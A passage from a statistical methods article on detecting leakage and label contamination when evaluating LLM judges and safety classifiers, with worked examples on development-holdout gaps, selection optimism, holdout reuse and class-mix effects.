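| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

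The effect was strongest for the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard, at 37.1%. It was close to zero whenever the judges were GPT-4o and Llama, even though each was judging its own student. The score can't show which judge is biased, because the two students' win rates add up to 100% and one biased judge therefore raises both halves of the formula. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare responses to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the three people's majority votes, Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

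They tested the other kinds of relatedness on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a student trained on the judge's outputs generated the training data for a second student, and the judge's preference remained almost as strong. The preference was much weaker when the judge was a different model from the same family as the student's teacher. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro still favoured students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, respectively, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro hardly did.

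The score also rose with the share of the generator's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. Within each model family, it was highest for the smallest student models. Among question types, it was lowest for those with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

Style seems to account for much of the effect. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' responses, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later run with Gemini 2.0, another model rewrote the responses to neutralise their style, and the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

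None of these experiments scored an evaluator against reference labels. Li and colleagues found that judges favour student models trained on related data, so applying their finding to contaminated labels is an inference. If GPT-4o picks the better of two responses partly by style, a judge with similar stylistic preferences should agree with the resulting label more often than an equally accurate judge with different preferences.

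One comparison is closer to the reward-model case. When the students trained on the generator's choices between pairs of responses, rather than on text the generator wrote, the average score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. A reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences also learns from choices, so the effect there may be modest. This is a guess, because the experiment measured how judges treated the students' responses, not how well the students judged.

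### When annotators see the verdict first

Human labelling does not prevent contamination if the labellers see a model's answer before giving their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by asking 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

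GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against those of annotators who worked without help, and Llama 3.1 70B's had 0.44. Each model, unchanged, scored 0.79 against labels from other annotators who had seen its suggestions first.

The suggestions may have contaminated the new labels, or they may have improved them by pointing out themes that unaided annotators missed. The theme "basing decisions on data", for example, went from 4 excerpts to 19. The experiment can't show which happened, because the task is subjective and there is no expert answer key. Even if some labels did improve, the annotators were no longer an independent check on the model.

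Expertise doesn't necessarily protect annotators from being influenced by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' average agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found a milder effect. Suggestions biased its annotators, but those who saw suggestions agreed with those who didn't as much as annotators without suggestions agreed with each other. The size of the effect evidently varies with the task and the suggestions, so it would be unwise to assume a figure for other settings, such as moderators who see a safety classifier's verdict beside each prompt.

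### When builders drop or change disputed items

Builders often check a benchmark's labels by running a strong judge on it and reviewing the items where the judge disagrees. This finds real errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) had experts examine items on which language models and crowdworkers disagreed, and the experts mostly sided with the models. But how builders then handle the disagreements can favour the judge they used.

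Some builders drop disputed items. Land and Bikel report that for the knowledge part of JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges, a language model rechecked the results of an automatic answer checker, and the builders discarded items where the two disagreed. This kind of filtering can inflate the score of the model used to filter. In an extreme case, a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 correctly labelled items, and the builders drop every item on which it disagrees with the label. That judge then scores 100% on the remaining items, while an equally accurate judge with independent errors still scores 80%. The remaining labels are all correct, so relabelling the items would not reveal the problem.

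Other builders have an expert review the items on which a judge disagrees with the label. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, and that judges A and B are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Against these labels, both score 74%. An expert who is always right then reviews only the items on which A disagrees with the label. This corrects 80 of the 100 wrong labels. The other 20 remain because A made the same mistake as the label, so the expert never reviewed them. The labels are now much more accurate, but the remaining errors all favour A. A scores 82% and B 78.8%, although both are right 80% of the time.

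Labels can also drift towards a classifier's verdicts through informal review during development. For example, a builder may read through a safety classifier's false positives, decide that some of the prompts really are unsafe, and change those labels without rereading the items on which the classifier and the label agreed. If the classifier or judge gives reasons, they may persuade the reviewer. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to review labels and found that it sometimes accepted another model's defence of a label when "subjective" would have been a better description. Reviewing a random sample of all items, without showing the reviewer the classifier's or judge's verdict, avoids this bias.

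These revisions usually affect the development set more than the holdout, because builders aren't supposed to read their evaluator's mistakes on the holdout. This creates a positive gap for the evaluator whose mistakes they read.

### Two judges and one development set

Suppose again that judges A and B are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no items, with independent errors. In the development set, 30% of the labels are copies of A's verdicts and the other 70% are true. All the holdout labels are true.

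A agrees with every copied label (30% of the development set) and with 80% of the true labels (the other 70%), so its development score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%.

B agrees with a copied label if both judges are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which happens 68% of the time. Its development score is 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 76.4%.

| Judge | Development | Holdout | Gap |
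|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0% | 80.0% | +6.0 |
| B | 76.4% | 80.0% | −3.6 |

The two judges' gaps have opposite signs. A harder holdout alone should not produce this, because it would lower both judges' holdout scores and make both gaps positive. This is the main reason to compare the gap across several evaluators rather than rely on A's alone.

But the result depends on the judges making different mistakes. Let s be the share of A's mistakes that B also makes, which is 20% when their errors are independent. B's agreement with A is 0.6 + 0.4s, and its development score is 0.74 + 0.12s.

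| Share of A's mistakes that B also makes | Agreement between A and B | B's development score | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 68% | 76.4% | −3.6 |
| 50% | 80% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 75% | 90% | 83.0% | +3.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 86.0% | +6.0 |

If B shares half of A's mistakes, its gap disappears. If it shares more than half, both gaps are positive, and a tester who looks only at A and B could easily conclude that the holdout is harder, when in fact B has benefited from labels it didn't help write.

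B's gap reaches zero when the correlation between the two judges' errors is 0.375, which is a realistic degree of overlap. Land and Bikel removed models from their panel until no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more, and the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. A judge from another developer is not automatically independent of A, because models from different companies can also resemble each other. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama had an F1 of 0.44 against the unaided human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels.

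### Random label noise

Reference labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to any evaluator, such as an annotator clicking the wrong button. If a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, an evaluator with true accuracy p scores p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. This is lower than p for any evaluator that is right more than half the time.

In the two-judge example, A is wrong on a fifth of the 30% of labels it supplied, so 6% of the development labels are wrong. If the same number were wrong at random, both judges would score 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 76.4%, which is what B scored on the contaminated set. B's errors are independent of A's, so A's mistakes affect B's score as random noise would and raise only A's score.

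The difference matters when a tester corrects a score for imperfect labels. Let S be the score and ρ the share of labels that are right. If the label errors are random, the true accuracy is (S + ρ − 1) / (2ρ − 1). With ρ at 0.94, the formula correctly turns B's 76.4% into 80%, but it raises A's 86% to 90.9%, which is further from A's true accuracy.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) corrects scores based on a language model's labels using another assumption, that an evaluator agrees with a label equally often whether the label is right or wrong. The true accuracy is then ρS + (1 − ρ)(1 − S), which gives a reasonable 81.7% for A but only 73.2% for B. A tester who doesn't know whether an evaluator shares the labeller's mistakes can't tell whether to adjust its score up or down.

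One way to find out is to look at the wrong labels themselves. In the example, A agrees with all of them and B with only 20%. Land and Bikel did something similar on a large scale, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. They gave 20,986 benchmark items to 114 models and modelled the chance that a model agrees with an item's label as

c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's overall ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the floor. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the label. They fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They flagged an item as a likely mislabel if d = 0 fitted better, because that meant stronger models were less likely to agree with the label. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 874 flagged items and classed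 81% as mislabelled or subjective.

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels on the flagged preference items, while other reward models agreed with 38%. Random errors wouldn't produce such a difference, but several kinds of leakage would. The model's developers may have trained it on the benchmark's items and labels, trained it on preferences from the same source as the labels, or selected it for its benchmark score. They trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets but have not released the data, so Land and Bikel treat the result as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

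Labels can also be wrong in a consistent way when no evaluator has influenced them. RM-Bench varies the style of responses, and its hardest chat items pair a deliberately short correct response with a detailed flawed one. Land and Bikel's method flags 32% of these items, and they suggest that the short answer's brevity can be a bigger fault than the long one's error. Such labels raise the scores of evaluators that favour short answers and lower the scores of those that favour detail. If they were common in the development set and rare in the holdout, two judges with opposite preferences could show score gaps of opposite sign between the sets, although neither had influenced a label.

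## Measuring the gap for one evaluator

Before blaming a positive gap on leaked items or contaminated labels, a tester needs to know how large the gap is, how often chance alone would produce one that size, and how many variants the builders tried on the development set.

### The gap and its standard error

For accuracy, the gap is

G = A_dev − A_hold

where A_dev and A_hold are the shares of right verdicts on the two sets. Suppose a safety classifier gets 368 of 400 development items right (92%) and 126 of 150 holdout items (84%). G is then 8 points. The set sizes here roughly follow the International Network's rule of thumb for dividing up labelled items.

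With other items from the same population, both accuracies would have come out slightly differently. The standard error of an accuracy A on n independent items is √(A(1 − A)/n). To compare two models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, squares their standard errors, adds them and takes the root. The same calculation works for one evaluator on two sets that share no items:

SE(G) = √(A_dev(1 − A_dev)/n_dev + A_hold(1 − A_hold)/n_hold)

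In the example, SE(G) is √(0.000184 + 0.000896), or 3.3 points. The 95% interval, G ± 1.96 × SE(G), runs from about 1.6 to 14.4 points. It excludes zero, but the true gap could still be small or serious.

The holdout contributes 83% of the variance. Doubling the development set to 800 items would reduce the standard error only to 3.1 points, while doubling the holdout to 300 would reduce it to 2.5. A team with money for 150 more labels should therefore spend it on the holdout.

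LLM judges add some noise because the same judge can give different verdicts on the same item. Miller recommends running the model several times per item and averaging, and advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its outputs are) just to reduce noise. In his example, where item difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per item cut the variance of a score by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of items, and running 150 items five times still gives a sample of only 150 items.

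F1 and kappa have no such simple formula, so a tester can use the bootstrap instead. The tester draws items with replacement from each set, recalculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting gaps.

### The smallest gap a test can detect

A test can also miss a real gap. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of samples to reach significance, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that. The smallest gap detectable with 80% power is therefore 2.8 × SE(G), or about 9 points in the example. If the true gap were 5 points, the test would miss it about two times in three. A non-significant result from a 150-item holdout is therefore only weak evidence that there is no gap.

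Detecting a three-point gap at accuracies near 88% takes about 1,840 items in each set. Miller's example needs only 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, partly because both models answer the same questions, so he can compare them question by question. That comparison isn't possible when measuring the gap for one evaluator, because the two sets share no items.

A large holdout can't make up for a small development set either. If accuracy is 92% on 400 development items, that estimate alone has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the smallest detectable gap would be 3.8 points even with an infinite holdout. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, includes a calculator for this kind of question and a simulation for cases where two models' results are correlated because some items are harder for both.

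### Items that come in groups

All of these figures assume independent items. Test builders often write several variants of one seed prompt, and an evaluator that gets one variant right will probably get the others right too. For groups of m items whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five variants per seed prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 400 development items then carry as much information as 133 independent ones, and the 150 holdout items as much as 50. The standard error rises by a factor of √3 to 5.7 points, and the interval for the gap widens to about −3 to 19, so it no longer excludes zero. The smallest detectable gap is 16 points.

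A tester doesn't have to guess the correlation. Miller calculates a clustered standard error from the item scores themselves:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i and s_j are the scores of two different items in the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such ordered pairs. If the evaluator tends to get items in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

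On real data from Anthropic models, this made the standard error 3.05 times as large for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the factor was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a problem. For RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10. Safety sets full of translated attacks, or of harmful requests in one jailbreak wrapper, may well behave more like DROP than RACE-H. (With only 30 seed prompts in the holdout, as in the example, the clustered standard error is itself a rough estimate.)

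### Reshuffling the split

A permutation test avoids the normal approximation. If the split was random and nothing about the development set favoured the evaluator, any other random split should have produced similar gaps. The tester can check this directly:

1. Pool the 550 items and keep a record of whether the evaluator got each one right. In the example it got 494 right and 56 wrong.
2. Draw 150 items at random and call them the holdout. The other 400 are the development set.
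3. Calculate the gap for this split.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Count how often the gap is at least 8 points in either direction.

In the example, about 0.7% of reshuffles produce a gap of 8 points or more. If the items come in groups, the tester has to move whole groups, so here each reshuffle would send 30 of the 110 seed prompts to the holdout. With the correlation of 0.5 from above, roughly 11% of reshuffles would produce a gap that large.

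The test assumes that the original split was random. If the builders collected the holdout six months later or from another source, a low percentage may simply mean that the two sets contain different kinds of items.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, ran a related check on a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle used 3,600 test items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking, and the 50 leading submissions generally did slightly worse on the public items. Blum and Hardt split the 8,400 items into random halves 20 times and found that chance differences between halves were large enough to explain this. The submissions failed on roughly the same items, so their scores tended to move together from split to split, and 50 gaps with the same sign were therefore much weaker evidence than 50 independent gaps would have been.

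### Fixing the threshold and the metric

The builders of a safety classifier should fix its threshold before anyone scores the holdout. If someone tries several thresholds on the holdout and reports the best score, that score is too high and the gap too small, which can hide a leak. The same applies to any other rule that turns outputs into verdicts, such as whether Qwen Guard's "controversial" label counts as unsafe, or which score out of five from an LLM judge counts as a pass.

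The choice of metric matters as well, because AUC ignores the threshold and accuracy depends on it. Suppose a classifier gives these scores, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Unsafe items | Safe items | Accuracy at 0.5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Holdout | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 87.5% | 1.0 |

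Every score is 0.15 lower on the holdout. The classifier still ranks all the unsafe items above all the safe ones, so the AUC gap is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5 it now misses one unsafe item, which makes the accuracy gap 12.5 points. Moving the threshold to 0.4 after looking at the holdout would remove the accuracy gap, but the gap is still a real loss of accuracy for a team that will run the filter at 0.5.

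AUC can also fall while accuracy stays the same. If the missed item had scored 0.01 instead of 0.45, accuracy would still be 87.5%, but AUC would fall to 0.75 because all four safe items would outrank it. Precision and F1 can also differ between the sets because the class mix differs. Reporting only the most striking of five gaps also introduces selection bias, so testers should choose the metric before scoring.

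### Picking the best of many prompts

Suppose a team writes 50 judge prompts, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and scores them all on 400 development items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/400), or 1.8 points. The team keeps the prompt with the highest score. How far above 85% will that score be?

If the prompts make independent errors, the probability that all 50 scores are less than t standard errors above 85% is Φ(t)^50, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The median highest score is therefore 2.20 standard errors above 85%, and the mean is 2.25. With a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, the winning prompt will score about 89% on the development set. It should score 85% on a holdout, because it is no better than the other 49.

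This is selection optimism. It produces a gap of four points although nobody has trained on a test item or looked at the holdout.

Prompts for the same underlying model usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If every pair of scores has correlation r, each score is the sum of a part that all the prompts share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so on average it doesn't inflate the winner's score. The optimism comes only from the separate parts, whose standard deviation is √(1 − r) times that of the full score. The table gives the expected optimism on 400 items, using the normal approximation.

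| Prompts tried | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.0 |
| 13 | 3.0 points | 1.5 |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 2.0 |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 2.5 |

With 100 items, the figures roughly double. They grow slowly with the number of prompts, so the size of the development set usually matters more than exactly how many prompts were tried. If some prompts really are better than others, part of the top-scoring prompt's lead is real and the optimism is smaller.

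Picking the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants with independent errors would account for nearly 4 of the 8 points between 92% and 84%. The other 4 are little more than one standard error. Anyone investigating a gap should therefore ask how many variants the builders scored, including the ones they discarded.

### Judge prompts tuned on small labelled sets

The clearest recent example comes from Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They needed a judge to rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text reproduced a set of facts. They labelled 540 texts by hand and repeatedly revised the prompt for the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to bring its ratings closer to their labels. They then froze the prompt and labelled another 108 texts as a holdout. The table shows agreement with the human labels for DeepSeek and four alternative judges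 that used the final prompt. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Judge | Kappa, tuning set | Kappa, holdout | Kappa gap | Exact-match gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 | +0.205 | +6.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | +0.021 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | +0.005 | −2.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | +0.001 | −5.6 |
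| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | −0.050 | −5.9 |

Kochelka and colleagues read DeepSeek's drop as a sign of overfitting. That is plausible, because DeepSeek was the only judge whose mistakes had guided the revisions. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the drop, since running the same prompt twice on the 540 texts changed DeepSeek's kappa by only 0.024.

But the holdout has only 108 texts. By the formula above, the 6.7-point gap in exact matches has a standard error of 5.3 points, so on that metric alone the drop could be chance. The kappa gap is more striking, but it has sampling error too. DeepSeek also agreed least with the humans on the tuning set, so tuning had not produced an impressive score even there.

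The choice of judge affected the study's main result. The penalty for texts based on false facts was 0.177 points on the five-point scale with DeepSeek as the judge, compared with 0.049 with Kimi. Without the holdout and the other judges, Kochelka and colleagues would have reported an effect more than three times as large.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge built with even fewer labels, 30 samples in total. Its builders drew the prompt's worked examples from 20 of them and validated the judge on the other 10, where its average agreement with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. They were right to keep the two groups apart, but ten samples are very few. For a yes-or-no judge with 80% accuracy, ten items give a standard error of almost 13 percentage points. The agreement score averages several graded dimensions, so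 its error should be smaller, but a rise of 0.06 on ten samples is still very weak evidence that the judge improved.

Software now does much of this selection. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tests five automatic methods for updating a judge's prompt as new human labels arrive. In one, a language model writes 12 new scoring rubrics, the system scores these and the current rubric on the same small batch of labelled items, and the best of the 13 becomes the new prompt. By default, the batch consists of the items that the previous update learned from. On the paper's schedule, it contains only 20 items at the second update and 102 at the sixth.

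Kleinkop and colleagues measure average error on a five-point scale, but the size of the problem is easier to see with a yes-or-no judge. If 13 candidates each had a true accuracy of 85% and made independent errors, the best score on 20 items would average almost 97%. The current rubric may also have an unfair advantage over new candidates, because it was written using those same items in the previous update. The design protects the final results because each update can use only past items, which leaves later items as a fresh holdout. Kleinkop and colleagues found that repeated updates can restore a judge's performance after the incoming conversations change, but no method or schedule was best in every setting. They also note that most research on automatic prompt optimisation tunes a prompt once on a fixed development set, so there are no later items to check the score against.

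### How a holdout wears out

A holdout is also subject to selection optimism once people use its scores to choose between variants. Repeated use can inflate the scores more than choosing from a fixed list does, because the builders use each score to decide what to try next.

Blum and Hardt demonstrate a deliberate attack that inflates scores on a leaderboard for yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. On a holdout of 150 items, 50 random submissions would raise the score from 50% to about 63%, though the same method would still score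 50% on new items.

No honest team would do this on purpose, but an engineer who keeps every prompt change that raises the holdout score is doing a milder version of it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, reproduced the problem with an ordinary workflow. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each, labelled them by coin toss, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout. Their simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept only those that also correlated strongly enough, and in the same direction, in the holdout. A classifier built from the best 500 attributes scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Checking against the holdout had inflated both scores about equally, so the gap between them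 was close to zero.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how much each query reveals. They describe it in terms of error rates, but it works the same way for accuracy:

1. Choose a step size, such as 2 points.
2. Score each new variant on the holdout without showing anyone the result.
3. If the score beats the last released score by more than the step size, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and release it. The first variant always gets a score.
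4. Otherwise, release the old score again.

For example, the first prompt gets 83.3% of the holdout right, and the team sees 84%. The next prompt gets 85.1%, which doesn't exceed 84% by more than 2 points, so the team sees 84% again. A third prompt gets 86.4%, and the team sees 86%.

With a step of 2 points, the released score can rise at most about 50 times, however many prompts the team submits. This limit leaves relatively few possible sequences of released scores, and each sequence determines in advance what a given team would submit next. Blum and Hardt apply a standard bound on sampling error to every variant that could appear in any of these sequences and add up the chances that the bound fails. The resulting error in the best score grows only as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for a leaderboard that shows every score in full.

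However, the guarantee requires far more items than most judge builders have. For 50 submissions on a holdout of 150 items, the theorem allows an error of more than 60 points at 95% confidence, whatever the step size. The Ladder may still work well on a set that small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Blum and Hardt also give a version with no step size to choose. It compares the new variant with the previous best on each item, and releases a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. They call this test heuristic. In simulations with 4,000 labels, it resisted their attack, while the ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to the photo contest, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

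The protection weakens if people can start again with a new account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, for binary classification, the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five engineers working on one judge should therefore share a single Ladder.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder gives no separate score for a variant that fails to improve on the best one, so it can't supply a gap for every variant. Dwork and colleagues had already set out the general problem of choosing each analysis in the light of earlier results, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Their reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, measures the development-holdout gap itself and reveals the holdout score only when the gap is large. It needs a tolerance T, such as 4 points, and a budget B for the number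 of large gaps it may reveal:

1. Add a little random noise to T.
2. For each variant, calculate the development score and the holdout score in private.
3. Compare the difference between them with the noisy tolerance, after adding fresh noise for this query.
4. If the difference is smaller, return the development score. The builders learn only that the two scores are close.
5. If it is larger, return the holdout score with some noise added, reduce B by one, and draw new noise for the tolerance.
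6. When B reaches zero, stop answering.

With T at 4 points, a classifier that scores 92% on the development set and 90% on the holdout would normally get back 92%. One that scores 92% and 84% would get back about 84.5%, and the team would use one unit of its budget. The noise hides the influence of any single holdout item, so builders can't tune a variant to individual items. A one-sided version reacts only when the development score is higher, which suits a search for positive gaps.

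When Dwork and colleagues repeated their coin-toss experiment with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. In another run, they correlated 20 of the attributes with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, the number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal a large gap. But to answer 50 queries to within 10 points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.3 million holdout items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used much less noise with 10,000 holdout items. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later improved the general bounds, but a holdout of 150 items is still far too small for such guarantees to help.

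Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes-or-no questions about the holdout and stops after a set number of "yes" answers. For instance, a team could ask whether the gap exceeds 10 points, and it could also ask about F1 or kappa. If the team stops after the first "yes", the chance of a false alarm on the fiftieth question is at most 51 times the chance for a single question chosen in advance.

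For a holdout of a few hundred items, it is more practical to look at the results rarely, record every look, and label new items once the old ones have guided a decision. New items don't restore complete secrecy, though. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model a private benchmark that draws fresh tasks each round, and show that developers gradually learn which kinds of task it contains and can specialise in them. Drawing fewer tasks per round slows this but makes each score noisier. A team that has seen its judge's results on three successive holdouts of mostly English jailbreaks will have a good idea of what to tune for before the fourth.

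## Comparing the gap across evaluators

Scoring several evaluators on the same two sets can help distinguish a leak from a harder holdout, as the two-judge example showed. But the tester has to check the class mix first, because a difference in mix between the sets can produce gaps of very different sizes across evaluators.

### How class mix opens a gap

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by how common the class is. For a safety classifier,

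A = h × A_harmful + (1 − h) × A_benign

where h is the share of harmful items. Take a classifier that gets 60% of harmful items and 95% of benign items right. If half the development set is harmful, it scores 77.5% there. If 90% of the holdout is harmful, it scores 63.5%. The gap is 14 points, although the classifier is exactly as good at each class as before. In general,

gap from mix alone = (h_hold − h_dev) × (A_benign − A_harmful)

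A classifier with 80% accuracy on both classes would show no gap on the same two sets. The effect is largest for classifiers that are much better at one class than the other.

The same arithmetic applies to any subsets with different accuracies, such as the mathematics and safety items in a reward-model benchmark. Malik and colleagues avoid part of the problem in RewardBench 2 by giving its six domains equal weight in the average, regardless of how many items each has.

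### Young's test of guardrail models

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open safety classifiers on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Each classifier ran once on each prompt, and a rule-based parser turned its output into a verdict. Here, the new prompts serve as the holdout and the public prompts as the development set, since the classifiers' builders could have trained or tuned on the public ones.

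Young reports the gap for nine of the ten classifiers. All nine did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 points.

The class mix differs a great deal, though. Young's totals are 935 harmful and 510 benign prompts, and the new set has 135 and 10. That leaves 800 harmful and 500 benign prompts in the public set, so the harmful share is 62% there and 93% in the new set. (The rows of Young's dataset table add up to 610 benign prompts, but only 510 fits the overall total and the reported accuracies.)

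Only the gaps in the table below are Young's figures. The other columns are calculated from Young's totals and accuracies. The mix column is calculated with each classifier's accuracy on each class fixed at its average over both sets. The last column gives ranges because Young doesn't report how many of the ten new benign prompts each classifier got right.

| Classifier | Gap (points) | From mix alone (points) | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
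|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 5 | 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 2 | 59% | 47–55% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 24 | 22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 20 | 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 3 | 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 16 | 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 14 | 49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 4 | 84% | 37–44% |
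| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 3 | 90% | 29–36% |

The difference in the mix of benign and harmful prompts accounts for about 24 points of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap. The classifier passes almost every prompt, so it scores well on the set with 500 benign prompts and badly on the set with ten. It caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so there is no good evidence that the new ones were harder for it to catch.

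For Qwen3Guard-8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen Guard, the mix of prompts explains only about 3 points of the 57-point gap. Its detection rate for harmful prompts still falls from about 90% to about a third on the new set. Young puts the margin of error for that set at 8.2 points, so chance can't explain a fall of this size.

The size of the adjusted gap depends on which set's mix of harmful and benign prompts is used as the standard. If Qwen3Guard got nine of the ten new benign prompts right, reweighting the new set to the public mix gives it a score of 53% on that set and a gap of 38 points. Reweighting the public set to the new mix leaves the gap at 57 points, because harmful prompts, where the classifier got worse, then make up 93% of both sets. Reweighting to the public mix also makes each of the ten new benign prompts count for nearly 4 points of the score. Reporting the two classes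 separately is usually better.

### Weak classifiers and other explanations

A small gap is weak evidence about leakage when the classifier is weak, because its detection rate has little room to fall. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 22% of the harmful public prompts, so its detection rate could not have dropped by more than 22 points even if all of those prompts had leaked. Young describes Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best generaliser because of its 6.5-point gap, but it caught only about half the harmful prompts in either set. It allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, so the parser apparently found neither verdict for more than a third of them.

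Young's abstract suggests that contaminated training data explains Qwen3Guard's fall, but the paper's discussion of limitations says that the study can't prove contamination. It says the gaps could also reflect a different distribution of prompts, overfitting to prompt styles or real differences in capability. Young also wrote the new prompts, and may have favoured attacks that seemed likely to succeed. The public prompts are mostly more explicit.

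The scoring rule may matter too. How Qwen Guard's "controversial" label was counted made a large difference in the test by Harsh and colleagues. If Young's parser didn't count that label as a detection, part of the fall could come from harmful prompts that the classifier labeled "controversial".

### The excess gap

Once the class mix is comparable, evaluators believed to be free of the suspected leak (reference evaluators) can show how large a gap to expect without it. The excess gap is the suspect evaluator's gap minus this expected gap.

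| Evaluator | Development | Holdout | Gap | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 94% | 81% | 13 | 6% → 19% |
| Reference 1 | 88% | 84% | 4 | 12% → 16% |
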